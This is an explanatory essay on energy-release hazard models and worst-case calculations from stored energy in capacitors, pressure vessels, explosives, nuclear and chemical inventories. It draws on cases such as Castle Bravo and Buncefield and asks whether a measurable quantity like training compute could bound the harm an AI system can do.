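# Energy-release hazard models and the search for a bounding quantity in AI systems

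## Energy as the cause of injury, and the parts of an AI system

An energy-release hazard model describes an accident as energy escaping from where it is held and reaching something it can damage. Engineers like these models because a machine cannot release more energy than it holds or receives from outside, so knowing that amount lets them set an upper limit on the damage before they know how the machine will fail. People who judge the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) would like a similar limit, and several measurable features of AI systems, such as the amount of computation used to train them, are candidates for the quantity that would set it.

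The idea of measuring a hazard by its energy came out of research on injuries, mainly in the United States between the 1940s and the 1970s. It replaced a much older habit of looking for someone to blame.

### From careless people to a physical agent

For the first half of the twentieth century, accident research looked mostly for faults in people. Songer's university lecture *History of Injury Epidemiology* describes two ideas from the period: the belief that some people are accident-prone, and the domino theory of H. W. Heinrich, a writer on industrial safety. Heinrich pictured an injury as the last of five dominoes. A worker's ancestry and surroundings produced a personal flaw such as recklessness or bad temper, the flaw led to an unsafe act, the act to an accident, and the accident to an injury. An employer could in principle prevent the injury by removing any of the earlier dominoes,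 but attention settled on the worker's character. Songer argues that car makers and insurers had a commercial interest in keeping it there.

Hugh De Haven studied why some people survived crashes and falls. In 1917, as a trainee pilot in the Canadian Royal Flying Corps, he was the only survivor of a collision between two training aircraft. He thought there were physical reasons for survival, whereas the common view, according to Ramsey (2015) in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, was that anyone who survived a crash was lucky. In the 1930s, working alone and without a degree, he dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet and collected newspaper reports of people who had lived through long falls. He picked eight cases, worked out the forces in each, and compared them with the injuries. He published the results, covering falls of 50 to 150 feet, in *War Medicine* in 1942. He concluded, in a passage quoted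 by Nader in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, that the body can take about 200 times the force of gravity if the force is brief and acts across the body's long axis, and that better structures in aircraft and cars could therefore prevent many injuries.

Stopping distance explains most of this. A body that arrives at speed *v* and stops over a distance *d* undergoes an average deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. De Haven recalled working out that a head striking a surface at 50 miles an hour suffers less force, if the surface gives by five or six inches, than the head of someone who slips and hits ice. The formula supports this. Stopping from 50 miles an hour over five inches produces a deceleration of about 200 times gravity, while a head that hits ice at 15 miles an hour and stops in, for example, a quarter of an inch undergoes about 360, even though the faster head carries eleven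 times as much energy. The amount of energy therefore doesn't determine how bad an injury will be, but it does determine how bad the injury could be if everything else went wrong, which is a weaker statement but the useful one for setting ceilings.

De Haven's eight newspaper cases are a small sample, and they include only survivors. His contemporaries objected for a different reason. In 1941, New York's chief medical examiner still held that nobody could generalize about injuries from one person to another because no two people were alike. Later work supported De Haven. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) reports that the Air Force officer John Stapp rode a rocket sled from 632 miles an hour to rest in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury.

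De Haven had shown how energy injures people but had not quite said that energy is the cause of injury. Epidemiologists were approaching the same idea. In 1949 John Gordon of Harvard observed that injuries, like infections, vary by season and place and occur in outbreaks, and he looked for an agent equivalent to the germ. He chose objects, such as a loose board or a glass-paneled door. Haddon's 1980 review, *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, explains why that was a mistake. In epidemiology, an agent is something without which the particular damage cannot occur, and people can fall without loose boards.

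In 1961 the psychologist James J. Gibson wrote that "injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange," and he listed the forms the energy can take: mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical. If every injury requires an exchange of energy, nobody can be injured where there is no energy to exchange, and a limited supply of energy limits the injury. Gibson also claimed that sorting hazards by form of energy could be exhaustive. An argument for an upper limit on injury needs a complete list, because the limit would not account for energy in a form that had been left out.

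### Haddon's two kinds of injury

William Haddon, a physician who later became the first head of the US government's road-safety agency, independently reached nearly the same conclusion three months after Gibson. His version, published in 1963, was broader and divided injuries into two kinds. In the first, too much energy reaches the body, or reaches it too fast, as in cuts, burns, electrocutions and radiation damage. In the second, something interrupts the exchange of energy that the body needs to live, as water does in drowning and as carbon monoxide and cyanide do chemically. Haddon put frostbite in the second group because a lack of heat causes the injury, and he compared it to a vitamin deficiency. *Injuries are not accidents* (Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez, 2014) still describes injury as the result of either energy beyond what the body tolerates or the lack of something vital, as in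 strangulation.

The second kind of injury is hard to bound with a measure of energy. A pond delivers almost no energy to the person who drowns in it, so a figure in joules doesn't show how many people it could kill. Carbon monoxide can be measured by weight instead. So can the water in a pond, but a person can drown in very little of it, and the number of deaths depends far more on who falls in than on the volume. So even among physical hazards, energy covers many cases but not all.

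In his 1963 paper, Haddon also distinguished the agent from whatever carries it. A power line carries electricity, a hot rivet carries heat, and a moving car carries mechanical energy. He called these objects vehicles, and he called living carriers, such as a biting animal, vectors. He compared confusing the carrier with the agent to failing to distinguish the mosquito from the malaria parasite. The distinction matters for counting because there are only a few forms of energy, each with a unit, while the list of dangerous objects is endless.

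### The ten countermeasures

Haddon's short 1970 essay, "On the Escape of Tigers", set out ten ways to reduce damage from energy, and he published a fuller paper in 1973. The premise, as Runyan and Baker (2009) describe it in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, is that damage follows when energy arrives in quantities or at rates that the body cannot withstand. The ten methods follow a logical sequence, from when energy accumulates to the long recovery afterwards. The table condenses the 1973 list as reproduced in *Haddon's countermeasures a better alternative to the hierarchy of hazard control*, a post on a safety website. The examples come from Haddon, from Baker and Haddon, and from *Materials-Handling Hazard Controls* (2005), for which Jensen, Patton and colleagues had engineering students look for uses of the list in warehouses and mines.

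| | Countermeasure | Example | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not build up the energy at all | Make no gunpowder | Amount |
| 2 | Build up less of it | Build cars with a lower top speed | Amount |
| 3 | Prevent its release | Block a forklift's raised forks before working under them | Release |
| 4 | Slow the release or spread it out | Use cloth that burns slowly | Release |
| 5 | Keep energy and people apart in space or time | Let nobody stand under a crane's load | Path |
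| 6 | Put a material barrier between them | Insulate electric cables | Path |
| 7 | Change the surface that people strike | Pad the dashboard | Point of contact |
| 8 | Strengthen what the energy might damage | Make buildings resist earthquakes | Target |
| 9 | Find the damage fast and stop it spreading | Send a rescue team to trapped miners | Target, afterwards |
| 10 | Repair and rehabilitate | Give physical therapy | Target, afterwards |

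Only countermeasures 1 and 2 change the amount of energy. The other eight deal mostly with its release, its path and the target, meaning the person or thing it can reach. Most of them also depend on something working when it is needed. The block under the forks has to hold, the insulation has to be intact, and the people under the crane have to have left. If the block gives way, the forks fall with the same energy they had before it was put there.

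The categories are sometimes less distinct than they look in the table. Jensen and colleagues suggest limiting a forklift's momentum with either a workplace speed limit or a device that caps the truck's speed. Both count as reducing the amount, but the rule has no effect when a driver ignores it, and the device can break. A motor too weak to push the truck any faster limits its speed without relying on either.

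Haddon had good evidence for distrusting measures that need people's cooperation. Baker and Haddon describe a test of professionally made television messages about seat belts, shown on one of two cable networks in the same town. The messages did not raise seat-belt use. Even in cars that would not start until the front-seat occupants had completed a sequence involving the belts, only about half of the drivers wore them, compared with a quarter in other cars. Haddon preferred airbags, guardrails and other protection that works even when the driver is drunk, inexperienced or suicidal.

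That indifference to causes appears throughout his work. He pointed out that insulation prevents electrocution whatever the reason someone touches the wire. He did not himself use the ten countermeasures to calculate ceilings, and he warned that the list was an aid to thought, not a formula for choosing a policy. In 1980 he extended it to every kind of hazard, including germs and warlike governments, by replacing "energy" with "hazard". This made the list harder to apply, because a reduction in energy can be checked with a meter, while a reduction in "the amount of hazard" can be checked only where the hazard is a quantity.

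### Ceilings and probabilities

A *worst-case bound* is an upper limit on the harm a system can do, no matter how it fails. A *bounding quantity* is a measurable amount, such as stored energy, from which one can derive such a limit.

If a crane holds a one-tonne load ten metres above the floor, the energy that gravity can release is mass times gravitational acceleration times height, or 1,000 × 9.8 × 10, which is about 98,000 joules. The fall cannot deliver more than that as long as the floor is the lowest place the load can reach and no motor drives it downward. This limit is the same whether the load falls because of a frayed sling, a tired operator or a saboteur.

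A probability estimate measures how likely a failure is. An engineer might judge that the sling has one chance in 100,000 of parting during a lift. That number depends on records of past failures and a list of the ways a sling can fail, and it will be wrong if the list omits a cause. The ceiling can be calculated without knowing the causes, but it will be wrong if any source of energy is left out. It also doesn't show when or whether the load will fall, and for a large enough crane it may be too high to act on. People who run cranes want both numbers. Before they understand how the machine fails, they can calculate only the ceiling, and people who build AI systems are in roughly that position.

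### The parts of an AI system

Most of the systems discussed here are built around language models. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The model processes text as *tokens*, which are often parts of words.

Developers train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, a program has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly whenever the prediction is poor. The *pretraining loss* is the model's average error on text that was not in its training data, so lower is better. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. *Training compute* is the total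 number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used across these stages.

Using the finished model is called *inference*. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and produces the next, usually with its parameters fixed. A hard task can require a great many tokens of intermediate working, and the computation used during inference is called *inference compute*. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including its instructions, any documents and its own earlier output.

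On its own, a model produces only tokens. *Tools* let it use those tokens to get information and take actions. Software around the model detects output in an agreed format and runs it as a command, such as searching the web, running a program, sending a message or moving money. The result comes back to the model as more tokens, and the cycle repeats. An *agent* is a system that works through a task in this way.

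An AI system runs on electricity, and a meter can measure how much it uses. The electricity supply limits how hot the computers can get, but it is of little use for bounding harm. A message that opens the gates of a dam takes very little power to send, and the energy that does the damage was already stored behind the dam. Any bounding quantity therefore has to come from somewhere else in the system. Training compute, loss, training data, inference compute and context length are all amounts that someone can at least try to measure, and an operator can list the system's tools. Does any of these limit the harm an AI system can do, as stored energy does for a machine?

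## How to work out a worst case from stored energy

A crane with one hanging load is an easy case, because it has one source of energy and the load can only fall. Most machines hold energy in several forms and places, and an engineer who wants an upper limit for the whole machine has to find all of it. A careful calculation has six steps.

1. Draw a boundary around the system, and note everything that crosses it, such as power cables and gas lines.
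2. List every form of energy inside the boundary. This list, with amounts, is the *inventory*.
3. Work out the most that each source can hold. A tank counts as full and a battery as fully charged, whatever their usual state.
4. Assume that all of the energy escapes.
5. Trace the energy from each source to the targets it can reach.
6. Only then give credit for *barriers*, meaning anything that stops or weakens the flow before it reaches a target.

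The order of the steps matters because an engineer who lets a safety valve lower the pressure in step 3 gets a smaller number, and later readers can't see that it depends on the valve. Leaving barriers until last gives one figure that holds even if every barrier fails and a second that depends on certain barriers working. The gap between them shows how much the system relies on its barriers.

### Why the ceiling needs no list of failures

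No process creates energy. Whatever leaves a system over some period therefore equals what the system held at the start, minus what remains at the end, plus what came in from outside:

energy released = energy stored at the start − energy left at the end + energy supplied

A system releases the most energy when no usable energy remains in it, so stored energy plus supplied energy is an upper limit on the release. The equation has no term for the cause, so the crane's limit was the same for a frayed sling and for sabotage. The limit also stays correct when someone discovers a new kind of failure.

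It is easy to forget the energy a device draws from its supply. A device that holds 80 joules and draws on a 100-watt supply can release 180 joules in one second and about 6,000 in a minute. The energy a connected machine can release therefore has an upper limit only over a stated length of time, or once somebody has cut the supply.

Engineers also have to judge where to measure stored energy from. They use the lowest state that the system can reach, which for the crane was the floor. A pit beneath the load would raise the figure. The lowest state imaginable would be one in which matter had turned entirely into energy. By *E* = *mc*², a kilogram of sand holds 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about as much as 20 million tons of TNT. Engineers leave that energy out of safety calculations because nothing in a workshop can release it. That judgment is sound, but it depends on knowing which energy conversions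 can happen, and engineers can't work that out from the conservation law alone.

### Energy trace and barrier analysis

Safety engineers have a formal method for the tracing steps, called energy trace and barrier analysis. *Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis*, a chapter in the textbook *System Safety for the 21st Century*, defines an incident as an unwanted flow of energy, and an accident as an incident in which the flow gets past inadequate barriers and harms people or property. The analyst works mainly from plans and drawings, so the analysis can start before the machine is built.

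The method is part of a larger one, the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT). According to the textbook chapter *Management Oversight and Risk Tree*, Bill Johnson developed MORT in the 1970s for the US Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy. Its chart is a branching diagram of possible faults with about 1,500 items. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the initiative began in the late 1960s and shifted attention from the unsafe acts and conditions around the worker and the machine, which earlier methods had focused on, to how managers controlled risk.

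In an accident investigation exercise summarized by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018), investigators use the energy trace to identify the unwanted physical changes around the time of the accident. They then use the MORT chart to examine how the organization had set up its controls and barriers. The NRI Foundation (2014), which distributes the MORT manuals, notes that analysts can also use the energy trace alone, which suits someone who only wants the worst case.

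The consulting firm Primatech recommends a similar approach for chemical plants. In its *A Novel Hard Analysis Method*, the analyst begins with the energy present, where it is and what holds it in, whereas many of the industry's hazard studies begin by asking what might deviate from normal or which valve might stick. Designers often know the main inventories, pressures and temperatures long before they have detailed drawings. Primatech also warns, in relation to step 5, that one form of energy can set off another. An analyst who stops at the first release will therefore miss most of the damage. For example, a runaway reaction produces heat, the heat raises the pressure, the vessel bursts, and flammable material escapes and may burn.

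### A charged capacitor

A capacitor stores ½*CV*² of energy by separating electric charge, where *C* is the capacitance and *V* the voltage. A capacitor of 1,000 microfarads charged to 400 volts holds ½ × 0.001 × 400², or 80 joules. The formula follows from physical law, but its inputs depend on the equipment. If the manufacturer allows a tolerance of 20 percent on the capacitance, and a faulty charger could reach 450 volts, the most the capacitor can hold is about 120 joules. Step 3 requires this higher figure.

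Judging whether 80 or 120 joules is dangerous requires a separate threshold. SLAC's *Hazard Analysis Procedure* (2026), from the US particle-physics laboratory in California, sets thresholds for lockout, in which a worker shuts off an energy source and locks the switch or valve so that nobody can restore it during repairs. Lockout is compulsory above 10 joules of stored electrical energy. Between 0.25 and 10 joules, the worker has to evaluate the hazard and consider lockout. At either 80 or 120 joules, the capacitor is well above the compulsory threshold, and it would drop to 10 joules only at about 141 volts. No physical law makes danger begin at exactly 10 joules, and the procedure allows for this by requiring an evaluation in the band below.

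SLAC sets no threshold for moving objects, raised loads, compressed air or chemicals, and requires staff to evaluate each situation. This makes sense because an 80-kilogram person walking at an ordinary pace has roughly 80 joules of kinetic energy, as much as the capacitor. Calculating harm from joules requires a *conversion factor*, the most harm that one unit of the bounding quantity can do. This factor differs between forms of energy and between ways of delivering it.

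Workers at SLAC don't normally lock out ordinary compressed-air lines for servicing, but SLAC cautions that a sudden burst of air can startle someone on a ladder into falling. The energy that injures the worker is their own gravitational potential energy, about 2,350 joules for an 80-kilogram person three metres up. An inventory with its boundary drawn around the pipework would omit that energy.

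### Compressed gas

Gas under pressure does work as it expands, and a vessel that bursts lets it do so all at once. Paulsen (2009), in *Pressure Systems Stored-Energy Threshold Risk Analysis*, reviewed how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory calculates this energy. The laboratory uses a formula that the report attributes to Baker:

*E* = *P*₁*V* / (*k* − 1) × [1 − (*P*₀/*P*₁)^((*k* − 1)/*k*)]

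Here *P*₁ is the pressure in the vessel, *P*₀ is atmospheric pressure, *V* is the volume, and *k* is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. Paulsen's example is a sphere four inches across that contains air at 260 pounds per square inch (psi), measured from vacuum. The formula gives 1,372 joules.

Paulsen lists other formulas for the same quantity. For the same sphere, Brode's formula gives about 2,300 joules and Kinney's about 2,800. All of the formulas are consistent with conservation of energy, but they count different things. Baker's assumes that the gas expands without friction and takes in no heat, which gives the most work the gas can do unaided. Kinney's assumes that the gas stays at a constant temperature, so it includes heat that the gas draws from its surroundings as it expands, which is supplied energy. Brode's also counts some energy that stays in the gas after it expands.

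The reference works that Paulsen consulted prefer Brode's formula. The laboratory kept Baker's because a change would disrupt its operations, confuse people and add little. Paulsen calls the choice conservative, since a real burst wastes some energy that a frictionless expansion would not. That is true, but another method can give a higher number than Baker's formula.

Choosing the pressure to use in the formula is a bigger problem. The laboratory uses the lowest of three figures: the maximum the supply can deliver, 1.2 times the relief valve's setting, and 1.2 times the pressure at which a component would burst. The supply figure is a physical maximum if it includes the effect of any heating. The relief-valve figure assumes in step 3 that a barrier, the valve, will work. If a cylinder at 2,500 psi feeds a vessel whose valve opens at 150 psi, the calculation uses 180 psi, which is too low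 if the valve sticks.

Paulsen converts the joules to an equivalent weight of TNT, 0.28 grams for the sphere, and looks up how far away an explosion of that size can injure someone. The distances are 12 inches for a ruptured eardrum and 13 feet for flying debris. They come from blast experiments, and the thresholds in Paulsen's reference works differ. One gives 2.4 psi as the lowest pressure that ruptures eardrums, and another gives 5.1. A cruder check, which treats the blast as a ball of gas expanding evenly, gives an eardrum distance of about six inches. The US standards institute, NIST, worked from Paulsen's report, and its *NCNR Pressure Vessel Stored Energy Limit Calculation* gives 21 centimetres, or about eight inches, for almost exactly the same energy.

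The laboratory requires no formal approval for a pressure system that stores less than 1,000 foot-pounds (1,356 joules). It had used stored energy to define a serious pressure hazard for more than 20 years without a documented analysis behind the limit, and Paulsen's task was to supply one. Paulsen argues largely by comparison with familiar objects. A car tire holds about 6,900 joules and a mountain-bike tire about 3,000, and people accept both in daily life. A full gas cylinder holds 1.3 million joules. NIST adopted the same limit and added a higher one, 16,270 joules, above which a committee reviews the equipment.

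The list of familiar objects also shows that a correct upper limit on energy can be a poor guide to injury. A party balloon holds 346 joules and a legal firecracker 461, but the firecracker is much more dangerous to hold when it bursts. The peak pressure from a bursting vessel is roughly the pressure inside it, and the balloon's air is only 1 psi above atmospheric pressure, which is too little to rupture an eardrum by either reference work's figure.

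The list gives 47,460 joules for the propane tank of a garden grill, counting only the expansion of compressed gas. Burning the roughly nine kilograms of propane in a full tank would release about 420 million joules, nearly nine thousand times as much. NIST warns that its limits leave out flammability, which it assesses separately. Anyone who copied the figure without the warning would underestimate the worst case by a factor of thousands, even if their arithmetic was correct.

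### Explosives

Armed forces have to decide how far to keep stored explosives from roads, houses and other explosives. The Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025) uses the formula

*D* = *K* × *W*^(1/3)

where *D* is the distance in feet, *W* is the weight of explosive in pounds, and *K* is a factor that depends on what needs protection. For 1,000 pounds the cube root is 10, so a *K* of 40 gives 400 feet.

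The weight comes from the inventory. The cube root is there because pressure is energy per unit of volume, and the volume that a blast has filled grows with the cube of the distance. Eight times as much explosive therefore produces the same pressure at only twice the distance. The Board describes *K* as "dependent upon the risk assumed or permitted," so *K* combines measurements of blast with a decision about how much blast people should have to accept. The table applies the Board's figures to 1,000 pounds of explosive that can detonate all at once.

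| *K* | Distance from 1,000 lb | Peak pressure | Chance that a small window (2 sq ft) breaks | Chance that a large window (10.5 sq ft) breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 ft | 1.2 psi | 85% | 100% |
| 60 | 600 ft | 0.7 psi | 41% | 100% |
| 100 | 1,000 ft | 0.3 psi | 6% | 100% |
| 150 | 1,500 ft | 0.2 psi | 1% | 49% |
| 328 | 3,280 ft | 0.07 psi | 0% | 0.8% |

For stores of less than 100,000 pounds, the Board allows inhabited buildings at *K* = 40 and public roads at *K* = 24. Ordinary buildings can generally withstand a 90-mile-an-hour wind, which exerts a pressure of 0.14 psi. A house at the permitted distance could receive more than eight times that pressure and lose most of its windows. The formula gives the distance at which the Department of Defense has decided to tolerate the remaining damage, rather than a safe distance. Keeping large windows intact would require about eight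 times the distance, which would enclose 67 times as much land.

The Board's rule for multiple stacks of explosive closely follows steps 4 and 6. Planners have to add the weights of all the stacks together unless they have built barriers to a specified design or have test data showing that one stack will not set off the next. Four stacks of 250 pounds therefore count as 1,000 pounds and require a safety distance of 400 feet. With approved barriers, only the largest stack counts, and the distance falls to 252 feet.

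Energy can reach a target through flying fragments as well as blast. The Board classes a fragment as hazardous if it carries 79 joules or more. That is about the energy of a person walking, but a fragment delivers it through a small area. The Board sets a separate distance for fragments, where hazardous ones would land at a density of one per 600 square feet, so some would still land farther away. A fire could also launch a stored rocket, which could fly for miles. An energy trace would identify this path, but the Board tells planners to disregard it because it considers distances based on a rocket's designed range impractical.

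### Radioactive material

The danger from plutonium dust depends mainly on how much of it people breathe in, and analysts measure the plutonium in grams or in units of radioactivity. The argument for a ceiling still holds in these units, because an accident cannot release more plutonium than the building contains. However, an accidental nuclear chain reaction can add new radioactive products to the inventory, so the U.S. Department of Energy's *Airborne Release Fractions/Rates and Respirable Fractions for Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities* (1994) covers that case in a separate chapter.

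For other accidents, the Department estimates the release by multiplying five factors:

release = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor

The material at risk is the largest amount of material the accident could affect, and the damage ratio is the share of it that the accident actually affects. The airborne release fraction is the share of the affected material that gets into the air. The respirable fraction is the share of the airborne material fine enough to inhale. The leak path factor is the share of the airborne material that escapes through filters, walls or other confinement.

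The Department gives an example with 1,000 grams of material, of which an explosion would leave 600 untouched. The other 400 grams is split equally between a form that releases a lot and a form that releases little, so each has a damage ratio of 0.2. To complete the calculation, we can assume that 1 percent of the first form and 0.1 percent of the second become airborne, which puts 2.2 grams into the air. If half of that is fine enough to inhale, and a tenth of the inhalable part escapes the damaged building, the release is 0.11 grams.

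With every factor set to 1, the release would be the full 1,000 grams, about nine thousand times as much. Only this larger number follows from the inventory alone. The Department writes that "the only definitive bounds" for the airborne and respirable fractions are 1.0. It calls its own lower values reasonable bounds, drawn from experiments in which researchers burned, spilled and blew up materials under controlled conditions. It doesn't know whether a given value would cover 90, 99 or 99.9 percent of accidents, and it says it never intended the data as "absolute proof of anything."

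Several choices lower the result below the strict ceiling. When an experiment gave a range of respirable fractions, the Department generally took the one measured alongside the highest airborne fraction, even if another trial had produced a higher one, to avoid what it considered an extreme combination. It counts particles up to 10 micrometres across as respirable, while other bodies have used limits of 3.5, 5 or 15. It asks analysts to estimate the damage ratio as realistically as they can. These choices are defensible when planning a real building, since assuming that a whole block of metal turns into fine dust would make most nuclear work look impossible. For gases, the Department sets both fractions to 1, because all of a gas can escape and people can inhale all of it.

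The leak path factor accounts for barriers and comes last, as step 6 requires. Because the formula is a product, a reader can set that factor back to 1 to see what the filters contribute.

### The largest tank in a chemical plant

US law requires many chemical plants to calculate a worst case and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), the owner finds the largest amount of a hazardous substance in any single vessel or pipe, assumes that all of it escapes, and calculates how far away it could still do a specified level of harm.

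The mass in the tank is a physical limit, but regulators chose nearly all the other assumptions. They assume that a toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, although a tank that splits open can empty faster. They also assume that a spilled liquid spreads into a pool one centimetre deep, and that the wind blows at 1.5 metres per second in stable air, which disperses the gas slowly. For an explosion, they set the threshold for harm at a pressure of 1 psi, slightly stricter than the 1.2 psi that the Department of Defense accepts at inhabited buildings.

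Owners who use a TNT-equivalent model for a flammable cloud explosion count only 10 percent of the available energy, although conservation of energy allows up to 100 percent. Counting all of it would multiply the distance to 1 psi of overpressure by about 2.2, because distance grows with the cube root of energy. The 10 percent figure may well be closer to what real clouds release, but it is an estimate for a bad explosion, and the upper limit is higher.

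The rules on barriers are stricter, and they are a good model for step 6. In the worst case, an owner can count only passive measures, which work without power or human action, such as an earth wall around a tank. Alarms and automatic shutoffs don't count. A passive measure counts only if it would survive the event that caused the release and still work.

The regulators make one exception, for administrative controls on quantity. If the operator has a rule that a 100-tonne tank is never more than half full, the worst case is 50 tonnes. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* defends this on the grounds that such rules have been reliable in the past and that the exception encourages companies to keep less on site. The operator must still count anything that might go into the tank during an emergency. But a fill limit, like a speed limit for forklifts,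 only works if people follow it, and here the calculated worst case depends on it.

The choice of a single vessel matters even more. A smaller tank can count as the worst case if it is hotter, at higher pressure or nearer the fence, so that its contents would reach farther. If a closed valve separates two connected tanks, EPA does not require the owner to add their contents together. But EPA's rule for spills into water, *Worst case discharge* in the Code of Federal Regulations, counts interconnected containers together. Two linked tanks holding 50 tonnes of ammonia each could therefore have a worst case of 50 tonnes for the air and 100 tonnes for the river, because the two rules draw the boundary from step 1 differently.

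EPA has had doubts about the single-vessel rule. Primatech reports that the agency once listed numerous incidents at plants that stored many small containers side by side, then asked for comments on whether to count such containers together. Even when vessels are counted one at a time, the zones cover about half the country's population. In comments on changes that EPA proposed in February 2026, Earthjustice and other groups said that more than 177 million Americans are in at least one zone. Zones that broad give emergency planners little help in deciding where to start. The regulations also require most plants to analyze more likely, less severe accidents, and these analyses can take credit for alarms and shutoffs that would still work.

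The single-vessel rule also limits what the calculation must include. According to EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels*, a worst-case model need not consider how a release from one vessel might affect another. If a burning tank can heat the one beside it until both fail, the most that could physically be released is the contents of both tanks, but the legal worst case is still the contents of the larger one.

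## How energy bounds fail, and five tests for a bounding quantity

No accident has ever released more energy than was available. Ceilings on harm have still turned out wrong, because the conservation law covers only part of the calculation. In full, the calculation is

worst-case harm = *k* × (*Q* + *S*)

where *Q* is the stored energy, *S* is the most that can flow in from outside, and *k* is the conversion factor. Engineers still have to find every part of *Q*, put a limit on *S* and know *k*, and they have gone wrong on all three.

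### Castle Bravo

The best-known story about a wrong energy calculation concerns Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The bomb's fuel contained lithium, which occurs naturally in two forms. When neutrons strike lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The usual explanation for the error is that the designers treated the more common form, lithium-7, as inert, but it produced tritium too.

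This story is apparently untrue, though it would have been a good example of a source missing from an inventory. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that lithium-7 played only a minor part in Bravo's yield, according to modern calculations at Los Alamos. Colleagues at Livermore, another US weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect a different flaw in the 1954 calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and they think the real reason for the underestimate may never be known. The designers did know little about lithium-7, however. A journal published one of the first papers on these reactions on the day of the test, and by July Los Alamos had a figure for tritium production more than six times as high as the paper's.

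Bravo's 15-megaton yield was also within the upper limit its designers had given. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, cite a telegram of February 18, 1954, in which the designers gave the task force the most probable yield and an upper limit, which they did not expect the bomb to reach but wanted safety planners to allow for. The task force used the upper limit to protect people and the most probable yield to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had aircraft keep a distance suited to an even larger explosion, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

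Even so, fallout from Bravo exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the high yield made this worse but did not cause it. A 7-megaton test later that spring produced a cloud about as tall and wide as Bravo's, and every test in the series at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap, one of the inhabited atolls. Bravo also exploded over a reef, and the larger pieces of pulverized coral fell quickly. The two historians worked for Los Alamos and the US Defense Department, so they had some interest in showing that the task force had been careful, but the telegram is good evidence that the limit existed before the test. Bravo stayed within that energy limit, but the limit did not protect the islanders because the harm depended on where the dust came down.

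Paulsen's figure for the garden grill is a better real example of fuel counted as inert, because it left out the burning of the propane.

### Buncefield

On the evening of December 10, 2005, a pipeline began filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, near London, with petrol at about 550 cubic metres an hour. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, which supervised the official inquiry, reconstructed the night in its initial report. The tank's gauge stuck at about three the next morning, and the tank was full by about 5:20. At that pumping rate, some 1,300 cubic metres had gone in while the gauge showed no change. A separate switch that should have cut off the supply did not work. Petrol ran over the top for 40 minutes, broke into droplets as it fell, and evaporated. The vapour formed a cloud about two metres deep that spread into car parks outside the depot, and at 6:01 it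 exploded.

FABIG, an industry group for fire and explosion engineers, puts the spill at 300 tonnes and the damage at about $1.5 billion in its case history *Hertfordshire Oil Storage Terminal, Hemel-Hempstead, UK, 10 December 2005*. The explosion injured 43 people and killed nobody, probably because it happened early on a Sunday.

A method in use at the time would have predicted pressures of 0.3 to 0.7 psi in the car parks. The investigators first estimated the actual pressure at 10 to 15 psi, and later work raised the estimate to more than 29 psi in most of the cloud. Taveau (2012) compares 29 psi with the 0.73 psi that common hazard assessments would have given, a ratio of about 40.

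Engineers knew how much energy petrol contains but misjudged how fast the vapour would burn. A flame moving through vapour pushes gas ahead of it. If the gas flows around obstacles, it becomes turbulent, which makes the flame burn faster and push the gas harder. Engineers knew that the dense pipework of a refinery could have this effect, but the ground under the Buncefield cloud had very little pipework, only trees and undergrowth along a lane. In 2007 the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* listed the trees as a possible cause but found no clear evidence of a detonation, in which the burning travels with a shock wave faster than sound. According to FABIG, later large-scale experiments confirmed that dense vegetation had sped up the flame until the cloud detonated. The trees added little energy but greatly increased the harm that each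 joule could do.

The advisory group believed that no hazard assessment before the accident would have anticipated such a severe explosion. FABIG argues that an assessment should have, and lists earlier explosions of large vapour clouds, including one at Port Hudson in 1970 that investigators had already attributed to a detonation. Both may be right, because assessors relied on models that ruled out a severe explosion in the open, and the accident record contradicted those models.

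At Buncefield, the blast would not have exceeded a ceiling that counted all the energy. Burning 300 tonnes of petrol releases about 1.3 × 10¹³ joules, equivalent to roughly 3,000 tonnes of TNT. By the cube-root formula for stored explosives, that much TNT would produce a pressure of 1.2 psi at a distance of 2.3 kilometres. The actual pressure had dropped to around that level within about 150 metres of the cloud's edge, or 350 metres from its centre if we treat the cloud as a circle. The ceiling would have overstated the distance by a factor of nearly seven, and planners following it would have had to keep buildings off more than 40 times as much land.

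### Energy in the surroundings

The explosion at Buncefield also set fire to more than 20 large storage tanks, which burned for days. An inventory of Tank 912 would have included none of their fuel. The accident also removed a barrier, because the pumphouse that supplied the depot's firefighting water was next to the spill and probably blew up when vapour inside it ignited.

Very little energy can set off a disaster like this. A spark of less than a thousandth of a joule can ignite petrol vapour, and burning the spilled petrol alone could release more than 10¹⁶ times as much energy. A limit on the spark's energy would have been correct but would not have bounded the damage. The worker who falls off a ladder when startled by a burst of air is a smaller example, and a computer that sends commands to other machines can be a much larger one.

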